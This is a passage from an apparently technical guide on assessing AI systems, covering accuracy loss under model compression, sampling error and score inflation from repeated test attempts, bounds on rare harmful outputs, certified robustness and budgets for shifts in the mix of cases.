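- **Format.** Under compression, writing an answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, and writing it in a strict template (a data format called JSON) was 2.1 times as fragile. Most of the additional failures with templates were errors of form.

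As with the classification margin in the previous section, an answer survives as long as the disturbance is smaller than its lead, which here is narrow. Compression and unfamiliar inputs both disturb the model's computation, so an answer that barely survived compression is plausibly vulnerable to an unfamiliar input. This remains a conjecture, because Wang and Bagci damaged only the weights and didn't test altered inputs.

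Their forecasts are good enough for choosing tests but not for replacing them. After measuring a compressed model on four tasks, they predicted its accuracy on the other twelve with a median error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points when they assumed that every ability declines equally. Checking that a model stays within one or two points of its original accuracy therefore requires direct measurement. The shared order also differed between models under GPTQ, and it did not hold reliably for long answers such as program code and step-by-step reasoning.

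### Studies in which quantisation did little harm

Two studies of altered prompts reached a more favourable conclusion. Ayadi and colleagues tested six quantisation methods at 2 to 8 bits on trivia questions with 15 kinds of everyday disturbance, including typing errors, slang and emojis. On the altered questions, the 4-bit versions of LLaMA-3-8B were nearly as accurate as the 16-bit original. Several methods also made the model's uncertainty a better guide to whether its answer was right.

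Their main result is that this second quality, which they call reliability, peaks at 4 bits when the models compared take up the same total memory. In that comparison, a 4-bit model has four times as many weights as a 16-bit one. The result is a reason to choose a large quantised model over a small unquantised one. It doesn't show that quantising a given model improves it, and an assessor usually wants to know how compression affected a given model. At 2 bits the models' outputs moved far from those of the originals, and pruning made both accuracy and reliability worse as the share of removed weights rose from 10% to 50%.

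Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, studied 12 models that write program code. They altered the task descriptions with random capital letters, synonyms, or a translation into German and back, and compared how much the original and the quantised model lost:

relative robustness score = (drop in the original's success rate)/(drop in the quantised model's success rate).

A score above 1 favours the quantised model. It came out ahead in 65 of the 126 comparisons (51.59%), the original came out ahead in 54 (42.86%), and 7 were ties. If quantisation made no difference and each untied comparison were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 65 to 54 would happen about a third of the time. The comparisons also share models and programming problems, which weakens the evidence further. The results support the claim that quantisation did no consistent harm, but not the claim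 that it made the models more robust.

Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, and the quantised models generally withstood more of it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers added noise only to weights that training could still adjust. Quantisation software normally freezes the rounded weights, so the quantised models may have received less noise. This test also didn't vary the models' inputs, which are what users change in practice.

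The amount of compression probably explains most of the disagreement between these studies and the work on pruning. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits leaves most weights close to their old values, whereas Liebenwein and colleagues removed most of the weights. Ayadi and colleagues found damage at 2 bits and from pruning, which fits this explanation. Model size also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. Quantisation to 4 bits damaged Qwen3-1.7B far more than Qwen3-4B, yet among the code models, those with 1 to 3 billion parameters tended to gain from quantisation and those above 7 billion tended to lose.

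The choice of measure can also change which model looks more robust. Suppose an original model falls from 60% to 50% under a shift and its compressed version falls from 50% to 45%. The relative robustness score is 2, which favours the compressed model, but users would get more correct answers from the original. Prune potential, which compares the two error rates on the shifted data, would favour the original. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, quantisation lowered ordinary accuracy by only about one point or less on average, so the choice of measure matters more for heavily compressed models. Their alterations were also mild. A misspelt question is usually still easy to understand, while noise can hide the details that an image classifier relies on.

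### Comparing the compressed model with the original

An assessor should ask for both the original and the compressed model and run them on the same items. The compressed model should be the exact file that will be deployed, because small choices in how it is prepared can affect the results. Singh compared the compression methods GPTQ and AWQ on eight combinations of model and benchmark, and in five of them, drawing different sample text changed which method did better. The prompts and the scoring program must also be the same for both models. In one of Singh's checks, changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's output was the same.

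The next step is to write down a tolerance for each dataset before looking at the results. The tolerances below are only examples. The last column gives the minimum number of items for a churn of 12%, from Singh's calculations.

| Data | Largest acceptable difference from the original | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test items | 1 point | 7,420 |
| Hard items | 2 points | 1,855 |
| Each shift expected in use | 2 points | 1,855 |
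| One type of shift that the developer did not train or tune for | 3 points | 825 |

Wang and Bagci's results suggest that the hard items should include questions with rare answers, questions that the original model only just gets right, and tasks that require output in a strict format. Long answers need their own test set, since results on short answers do not predict results on long ones well. Multiple-choice items are not a substitute for written answers if the system will write text in use. The compressed model must also reach the score its use requires on the shifted data, because the original may already be too weak there.

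For each set, the assessor counts the items that only the original gets right and the items that only the compressed model gets right. Let n be the number of items, p the churn, and d the compressed model's accuracy minus the original's. A 90% confidence interval for the true difference is approximately

d ± 1.645 × √((p − d²)/n).

The compressed model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is two points, and 7% of 2,000 items are newly wrong while 6% are newly right. The difference is −1 point and the interval runs from −2.3 to +0.3, so the test has not shown that the model is within two points of the original. With the same percentages on 4,000 items, the interval runs from −1.9 to −0.1 and the model passes. An assessor who doesn't mind an improvement need only check the lower end. Finding no significant difference is not enough for a pass, because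 a small test will seldom detect one.

The assessor should then read the items that the original model got right and the compressed model gets wrong, including those from test sets that the compressed model passed. If these items share a topic, language or type of image, the assessor should collect more of that kind and test the compressed model on them as a separate set.

If the model fails on any set, the developer can supply a less compressed version. Iterative pruning produces a series of such versions, and quantising again at 8 bits instead of 4 takes little compute. Running the same comparison on each version shows the level of compression at which losses begin, and the assessor can accept the smallest version that passes on every set. If no version passes, the developer can retrain with altered data or keep the original.

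## Allowing for sampling error and repeated attempts

A system that scores exactly at the pass mark may really be slightly below it, because a test contains only a sample of the possible items. The more versions a developer tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. An assessor should therefore check that a system truly reaches the pass mark under the original conditions before testing it under changed ones.

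### The standard error of a score

Suppose that a benchmark has 500 items and a pass mark of 90%, and that a system's true accuracy is 88%. True accuracy is the share of items the system would get right across the whole test distribution. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If each answer is right with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p). The score is the average of n answers, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n if the answers are independent. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is the square root of that:

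SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.88 × 0.12/500) = 1.45 percentage points.

The system needs 450 right answers to pass, and on average it gets 440. The number of right answers, X, follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of passing is

P(X ≥ 450) = the sum over k from 450 to 500 of C(500, k) × 0.88^k × 0.12^(500 − k) = 9.4%.

A system whose true score is two points below the pass mark passes about one time in ten. If the test had 5,000 items, the standard error would be 0.46 points, and the system would pass less than once in 100,000 tries.

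The calculation is too optimistic if the items resemble each other. Test authors often write many items from one template, and a system that fails one of them tends to fail the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends the standard correction, which replaces n with an effective number of items:

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of items per template and r is the correlation between answers to items from the same template. If the 500 items come from 50 templates with ten items each, and r is 0.1, they are worth only about 263 independent items. The standard error rises to 2.0 points, and the 88% system passes roughly one time in six.

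### How repeated attempts inflate a score

Suppose the developer makes ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 88%, and tests each on its own sample of 500 items. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.094)^10 = 63%.

In practice, developers usually test every version on the same 500 items, and the versions make many of the same mistakes. Their scores therefore rise and fall together, and ten attempts give fewer than ten independent chances to pass. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, a normal approximation puts the chance of at least one pass at 39%. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 19%. If all ten versions give identical answers, it is 9.4%, the same as for a single attempt. At 88% accuracy, a correlation of 0.5 means that two versions differ on about 11% of items, close to the median churn of 12.0% that Singh found between compressed models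 and their originals.

Correlation also makes repeated success less convincing. If the 500 items happen to be easy, all ten versions may pass, and the tenth pass adds little to the evidence from the first.

A developer who submits the best of several versions will usually report a score that is too high. For ten equally good versions with independent scores, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. In the example, the highest score would average 90.2%, which is a pass, although all ten versions have a true accuracy of 88%. With 100 versions, the average highest score would be 91.6%. With ten versions whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, it would be 89.6%.

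Stopping training at the first passing check has a similar effect. If a model's true accuracy has levelled off at 88% and the developer keeps checking it on the same items, small changes in the weights may eventually produce a score of 90%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) includes checking a stopping condition among the ways people overfit to held-out data. Successive checkpoints are usually very similar, so each check inflates the score less than testing a separate version would, but there may be hundreds of checks. Repeating an unstable training recipe until one run passes is another form of selection.

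The inflation can be much larger if the developer uses earlier scores to design the next version. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack on a contest leaderboard, where the task is to guess hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the combined list would score about 61%, by a normal approximation. On new items it would still be right only half the time.

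In this attack, the error grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions. If someone chooses all the versions before seeing any score, the error grows only in proportion to √(log(k)/n). Few developers would attack a benchmark deliberately, but anyone who keeps the changes that raised the score and drops the others does something similar on a smaller scale.

### Remedies and what they cost

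The simplest remedy is to judge the system by a lower confidence bound instead of the raw score. The 95% lower bound is the true accuracy at which the system would have only a 5% chance of scoring as high as it did. For a score of 450 out of 500 it is 87.5%, so a score exactly at the pass mark does not rule out a true accuracy of 88%. For the lower bound to reach 90%, the system needs at least 462 right answers, or 92.4%. (A later section discusses building this reserve into the pass mark.)

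This rule rejects many good systems when the test is small. The table compares it with other rules for one system that should fail and one that should pass. All attempts are independent.

| Rule | Chance of passing, true accuracy 88% | Chance of passing, true accuracy 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 90%, one attempt | 9.4% | 95% |
| Score of at least 90%, three attempts | 26% | Over 99% |
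| Score of at least 90%, ten attempts | 63% | Over 99% |
| Score of at least 90% within ten attempts, then again on 500 new items | 6% | 95% |
| Lower bound of at least 90%, one attempt | 0.1% | 41% |
| Lower bound of at least 90%, ten attempts | 0.9% | Over 99% |

The lower-bound rule in the last row is less reliable when a system can be tested repeatedly. A system with a true accuracy just below 90% has a 4% chance of meeting the rule in a single attempt, but a 33% chance of meeting it at least once in ten. To keep the total risk at 5%, the assessor can divide it by the number of attempts and allow 0.5% for each of the ten, which raises the required score to about 93.5%.

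A fresh final test set removes the bias from selection, because nobody has used its items to choose or adjust the system. It does not remove sampling error, so the 88% system still has a 9.4% chance of passing. The assessor should therefore apply the lower bound to the fresh set too. A fresh set requires collecting and labelling new items from the same test distribution, and another is needed if the developer returns with a revised system after seeing its score.

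Limiting the number of attempts takes the assessor almost no effort, but it gives the developer less information for improving the system. The limit works only if the assessor controls the test. On a public benchmark, the assessor can't count private attempts, so they should ask how many versions the developer scored and treat the answer as a minimum.

The assessor can also reveal less about each result by telling the developer only "pass" or "fail" and retiring the test set after the first pass. Until then, every result is a fail, so the developer cannot use the feedback to work out which items a version got right. The chance of a false pass in k attempts is then at most k times the chance in one attempt, however the developer chooses each new version. Dwork and colleagues generalise this idea in a method called SparseValidate, which limits both the number of attempts and the number of "yes"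 answers. The drawback is that the developer does not learn whether a failed version was close to passing.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for contests, gives more feedback. It compares each submission's error with the lowest error shown so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the old figure stays. Contestants therefore cannot learn from small random gains. In a version that needs no tuning, the required improvement is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. If they differ on 12% of 500 items, this is about 1.5 points, so real gains smaller than that usually go unreported. Blum and Hardt used this version to rerun a Kaggle photo-rating contest with 1,785 real submissions, and the rankings hardly changed. They note that little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so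 the rerun was a better test of whether the Ladder does harm than of whether it helps. However, the Ladder withstood their voting attack, while Kaggle's usual leaderboard became strongly biased.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score. If they are far apart, the developer sees the held-out score with random noise added, which uses up one unit of a fixed budget. Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out. A large neural network often gets nearly all its training examples right, so the two scores would differ almost every time and the budget would soon run out. The proof also works with other initial estimates, so a separate development set could replace the training data.

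The guarantees for both methods require large test sets. Keeping the announced results of 100 submissions within ten points of the truth, with 95% confidence, takes about 415 items if the developer fixes all the versions in advance. For the same target, Blum and Hardt's formula for the Ladder gives more than 30,000 items, and the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem imply about 1.4 million, even with a budget of one. These figures cover the worst possible developer, and both methods may do well with far fewer items in practice. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the Ladder needs proportionally more items as a contestant holds more accounts. For a test of 500 items, pass-or-fail feedback and a fresh final set are easier to justify.

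### Evidence from machine-learning contests

Repeated use of a test set has usually done less harm than these worst cases suggest. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest, but their private scores only after it ends. If they had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

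In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two sets of scores agreed closely. The organisers of the remaining contest confirmed that its split was not properly random. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be greatest, the gaps in the largest contests were about one point or less. Two smaller contests had larger gaps. One had a public test set of only 90 items, and the other drew about 4,000 items from just seven people.

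One likely reason for this is that submissions are similar to each other, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes. Blum and Hardt offer another: contestants who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Results for automated tuning are also fairly reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no overtuning, or harmful adaptation to the validation data, in about 60% of tuning runs.

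The contest results are less reassuring for a system that only just passes. One extra point from overfitting hardly matters to a contestant, but it would let an 89% system pass a 90% threshold. Roelofs and colleagues also found more gaps too large to be chance than they would expect without overfitting, especially among the top submissions, although similarity between submissions can also produce this pattern. Most of the contests had thousands of test items or more, and a benchmark with 500 gives less protection against overfitting.

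*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that ImageNet models also kept nearly the same ranking on newly collected images. Every score can fall without changing the ranking, so this does not show that a model that only just passed on the original images would still pass on the new ones.

### Rare failures and the 3/n rule

Some pass marks limit a rare failure, such as a harmful answer, to a rate like 1 in 10,000. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = 3.0. If a test of n trials has no failures, the assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

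3/n.

After 500 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the assessor needs about 47,000 trials in total. Some reports use a two-sided interval, which gives an upper bound of 3.7/n when there are no failures, so an assessor should check which one a developer used.

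A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. An assessor who plans to extend the test after a failure should decide how before testing starts, because adding trials until the result looks good is another form of repeated attempt.

Kaur applied this reasoning to eight suites of safety tests for language models, each with between 250 and 2,100 items. If a model's harm rate is 1 in 100, a suite needs 299 items to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a suite needs 2,995 items, and none of the eight is that large. A model with that rate would get a clean result 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, a well-known collection of 520 harmful requests. A model with a rate of 1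 in 10,000 would get one 94.9% of the time.

Kaur assumed these harm rates and took only the number of items from each suite, so the audit shows what suites of this size can detect, not how safe any model is. Two of the suites do not measure harmful output, because one tests whether models refuse safe requests and the other consists of multiple-choice questions. The arithmetic is still reliable, and it means that a clean result on any of the eight suites is very weak evidence that a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

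The assessor must also count failures by response, because responses are what users receive. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which flagged four of the 328 prompts tested. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the report does not give the number of harmful ones, so the failure rate per response cannot be calculated from the published figures.

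Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harmful output, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to get as much evidence about whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would lower the odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative, and a real assessor would have to estimate them by running the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the experts base each prompt on the answers to earlier ones.

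### Methods for bounding rare failures of language models

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and researchers can use these probabilities to study failures that sampling would almost never reveal. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat the possible replies to a fixed prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Their program explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When a classifier marks a partial reply as harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total. The total can never exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, because it leaves out any harmful replies on unexplored branches.

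In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and gave a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the probability of one. With the same budget, the new method proved that the probability was at least 1.3 in a million. Such a lower bound can show that a system exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within one. It also depends on the classifier, requires access to the model's internal calculations, and covers only one prompt at a time.

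Other methods generate replies with a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and weight each failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. According to Nazeri and colleagues, these methods give estimates without guarantees. If the unsafe version rarely makes some kinds of mistake, the estimate will usually be too low.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language in which an assessor describes a population of prompts instead of a single one. The program draws independent prompts from this population, records how often the model's answers are acceptable, and computes a confidence interval. In driving scenes with right turns in the rain, the image-and-text model Qwen-VL gave safe answers at most 10% of the time, with high confidence. These intervals follow the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, so bounding a very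 low failure rate still takes very many prompts. The main advantage of Lumos is that the assessor has to write down the test distribution.

### The bounds hold only for the test distribution

More trials or a better estimator cannot make up for inputs that the test almost never contains. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but 1 in 100 inputs in use. It has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure, in which case the assessor would report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The report would be correct for the test distribution, but in use the system would fail 1% of the time, which is 100 times the reported limit. Similarly, a fresh test set and a lower confidence bound give a trustworthy measure of accuracy under test conditions, but accuracy may still be far lower when conditions change.

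Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

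## Choosing a measure of safety margin

Once an assessor has confirmed that a system reaches the pass mark, they need to know how far conditions can change before it stops being good enough. To measure this, they need a unit of change. Structural engineers use the factor of safety, but it does not carry over directly to AI systems.

### The engineering factor of safety

The factor of safety is the load a structure can bear divided by the load it must bear. A beam that must carry 10 tonnes and breaks at 20 has a factor of safety of 2. A beam with a factor of 1 can carry its required load and no more. Designers commonly use a factor of about 2 for the members of a building and 3.5 to 4 for pressure vessels. For aircraft they often use 1.5, because extra weight is expensive, and they compensate for the lower factor with strict inspection.

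This ratio works for a beam because load is measured in a single unit, and a beam that holds 15 tonnes will also hold 12. The changes an AI system faces have no common unit. Tuberculosis software, for example, may be used with a new X-ray machine, on more patients with HIV and on more people with scarred lungs. It may have plenty of margin against one of these changes and none against another.

Failures also do not always increase with the size of the change. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) replayed 28 recordings of a simulated robot arm and added errors of four increasing sizes to the movements. All 28 replays succeeded with no added error, and 17, 7, 0 and 2 succeeded as the error grew. The two that succeeded with the largest error had therefore failed with a smaller one. An assessor who tests only the largest expected change could miss failures at smaller ones.

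A ratio still makes sense for one specified change at a time. If an image classifier meets its requirement until pictures are 40% darker than normal, and users expect them to be at most 20% darker, the classifier has a factor of safety of 2 against darkening, but this ratio doesn't measure its margin against blur.

### Headroom in standard errors

The easiest measure to calculate is headroom divided by the standard error of the score:

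z = (score − pass mark)/SE.

Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a system gets 462 of 500 items right, or 92.4%. The standard error for a true accuracy of 90% is 1.34 points, so z, the number of standard errors between the score and the pass mark, is 1.8. Because z accounts only for sampling error, the same percentage score on a 5,000-item test would give a z of 5.7, although the system would be no more robust.

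To say anything about changed conditions, the assessor must also estimate σ, the standard deviation of the system's accuracy between settings. With headroom h and average harm d, the formula from the first section then needs only an allowance for sampling error. The chance that the system breaks its limit in a new setting is roughly

Φ((d − h)/√(SE² + σ²)).

With 2.4 points of headroom, a σ of 2 points and a shift that does no harm on average, the chance of falling below the pass mark is 16% after a test of 500 items and 12% after a test of 5,000. The larger test helps little because most of the uncertainty comes from the shift. A good estimate of σ requires results from several real settings, which few developers have. A σ of 2 points may also be too low. The sensitivity of three tuberculosis products fell by 12 points or more between the two groups of patients that Qin and colleagues compared.

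### Distance to the nearest failing input

Another approach is to ask how much an input must change before the system gives a different answer. For a classifier f and an input x that it classifies correctly, this distance is

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is usually the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For a linear classifier that answers with the sign of w·x + b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is r(x) = |w·x + b|/‖w‖, which is the classification margin from the section on training, calculated for one input. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the distance is 8/5 = 1.6.

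Neural networks have no formula for the safety margin, meaning the size of the smallest input change that alters the answer. An attack program can search for a small change that does this, but a better search might find a smaller one. Guaranteeing a margin requires a proof that no change within a given radius alters the answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get this guarantee by wrapping the network in a vote. The program makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives that answer with probability at least pA, and every other answer with probability at most pB. Then no change shorter than

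R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. R is called the certified radius. If pB is taken as 1 − pA, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With a σ of 0.5, a pA of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

The proof works out how many votes a change δ can cost. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winning answer on 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for that answer falls to

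Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

With a σ of 0.5, a change of length 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%. A change of length 0.64 reduces it to 50%, at which point another answer can win. No other classifier can lose more votes from the same change, so the guarantee holds for a network of any design.

In practice, the program estimates pA from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound on it. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, this bound is 99.93% even if every copy gets the same answer, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. Larger radii require more noise, which hides more of the image.

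Researchers usually report certified accuracy at a radius r, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) defines as the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius above r. The best current systems clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before a pretrained network classifies it. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) compared fixed noise levels with a method that chooses the level for each image. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of Cohen and colleagues, who reported their best model for each radius.

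| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | Sun and colleagues, noise chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | – | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

Certification has improved a good deal since 2019, partly because the newer systems use much larger networks. At radii up to 1.5, choosing the noise for each image did better than an earlier method of the same type, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than both. An assessor who knows which radius matters may therefore not need the more complicated method. Certification is slow. On one graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds for each small CIFAR-10 image with fixed noise and 23 seconds with their own method. Certifying 1,000 images would take about four hours with fixed noise.

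Other programs try to prove, without noise or voting, that an ordinary network's answer cannot change. They usually limit the largest change to any single pixel value instead of the total length of the change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, the corresponding network had an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

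The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000. These timeouts can make networks hard to compare. A wider version of the first network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%), which suggests that the extra accuracy came with a smaller safety margin. But the verifier timed out on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the first. If all the unfinished images were safe and the verifier had had time to prove it, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy.

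Size is another obstacle to verification. The contest included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models but are far smaller than most deployed models. Developers cut the transformers to two and three layers to make them verifiable, and the models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

An assessor can turn certified accuracy into a safety margin by finding the largest radius at which that accuracy still meets the requirement. If a use requires 60% accuracy, the version with a σ of 0.5 has a guaranteed margin of at least 0.5. If the use requires 74.4%, that version's ordinary score, the margin is close to zero.

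The main weakness of this measure is that everyday changes to an input often have a large Euclidean length. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values. Raising each by one brightness level out of 255 makes no visible difference, but the change has a length of 1.5. Brightening the image by 5% of the full scale gives a length of 19.4, far beyond any radius in the table. The system may still handle the brighter image well, but the certificate does not guarantee this. Certified radii are therefore most useful against tiny deliberate alterations and slight sensor noise. They are less suitable for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

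### A budget for changes in the mix of cases

A deployed system often receives the same kinds of inputs as it did in the test, but in different proportions. An assessor can then calculate a shift budget, the largest change in proportions for which the error rate is guaranteed to stay within its limit.

Call an input together with its right answer a case. Let p(c) be the share of case c in the test distribution, q(c) its share in use, and e(c) the probability that the system gets it wrong. Suppose that no case becomes more than G times as common, so that q(c) ≤ G × p(c) for every c. Then

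error in use = Σ q(c) × e(c) ≤ G × Σ p(c) × e(c) = G × tested error.

The error rate can therefore rise at most G-fold. If the limit is L, the system is guaranteed to stay within it as long as

G ≤ L/(tested error).

| Tested error | Guaranteed G with a limit of 10% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 2% | 5 |
| 1% | 10 |

When G is 1, no case may become more common, and since the shares must add up to 100%, none may become rarer either. A system exactly on the pass mark is guaranteed to keep passing only if the mix of cases stays the same, because any change might make the cases it gets wrong more common.

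The direction of a shift can matter a great deal. Moving from the South African tuberculosis sample to the survey population behind it lowers prevalence from 33% to 2%, which makes uninfected people 1.47 times as common. If the cases within each group stay the same, a tested error of 6.8% is low enough to guarantee a limit of 10%. A developer who tested at 2% prevalence and deployed at 33% would need a G of almost 17, and so a tested error of 0.6%. (These figures concern overall error. A clinic would also set separate limits for missed infections and false alarms.)

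The tested error should be an upper confidence bound rather than the raw error rate. A system that gets 10 of 500 items wrong has a tested error of 2% and an apparent budget of 5. The 95% upper bound on its error is about 3.4%, which reduces the budget to about 3.

Another version of the budget uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases:

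TV = ½ × Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

The cases that the system gets wrong are one such set, so the error rate can rise by at most TV. This bound holds even if the system answers the same case differently on different runs. The guaranteed budget is therefore the headroom, L minus the tested error. With a limit of 10% and a tested error of 5%, up to 5% of cases can be replaced by any others without pushing the error rate above the limit.

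The total variation bound suits shifts that involve a small number of very different cases, but it is almost useless for a broad, moderate shift. The move from 33% to 2% prevalence has a total variation distance of 0.31, so under this bound the error rate could rise by 31 points. Under the ratio bound, it could rise by at most a factor of 1.47.

If the assessor can divide the cases into groups, a worst-subgroup bound is usually more informative. Let w(g) be the share of group g in use and e(g) the system's error rate on it. Then

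error in use = Σ w(g) × e(g) ≤ the largest e(g).

If a system's error rate is within the limit for every group, the system still passes when the proportions of the groups change. This holds even for a system exactly on the pass mark, provided its error rate is the same in every group. Two systems with identical scores can therefore have very different margins, depending on how their errors are distributed across the groups.

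The tuberculosis product qXR, for example, correctly cleared 37.3% of uninfected former patients and 87.3% of other uninfected people. If these rates hold, it will meet WHO's target of clearing 70% as long as former patients make up less than about 35% of the uninfected people screened. A clinic can compare this limit with its own records, so it is more useful to the clinic than a general G.

To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10%, the assessor needs 29 test items from that group with no errors, or about 50 with one error. With 20 groups, keeping the total risk of a false pass at 5% raises the requirement to 57 items without an error in each group. The 10% bound assumes that the people or inputs within each group stay the same. A new strain of disease or a new X-ray machine could change every group's error rate.

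None of these bounds provides evidence about inputs that are absent from the test distribution. The ratio bound excludes them, because any increase from a share of zero makes the ratio infinite. The total variation bound allows a small share of them, but only by counting every one as a possible failure. The subgroup bound has no error rate for a group that nobody tested.

Developers can also train a system for the worst shift in a chosen set, a method called distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training distribution, they choose the network's weights to

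minimise the largest average loss under any distribution Q in the set.

If the set contains every distribution in which no case is more than G times as common as in the original distribution, the worst average loss is the average over the hardest 1/G of cases. If G is 5, the developer minimises the average loss on the hardest fifth. If the set instead contains all mixtures of some named groups, the developer minimises the average loss on the worst-performing group, and may have to accept a lower overall score.

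The choice of set matters more than the name of the method. When an assessor counts only right and wrong answers, the worst error rate under the ratio version is G times the ordinary error rate, up to 100%, so lowering the ordinary error directly improves the guarantee. Worst-group error has no such fixed relation to the ordinary score. An assessor should therefore ask which shifts the developer trained for, and measure the worst group's error on data the developer did not use.

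### Margins for robots and other physical systems

For a system that moves something, a small error in its output may be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. A robot arm that is 2 centimetres off course can still cross an empty table, but it may miss the handle of a cup. Tai defines the margin for an action a in a state s as the distance to the nearest action that would make the task fail:

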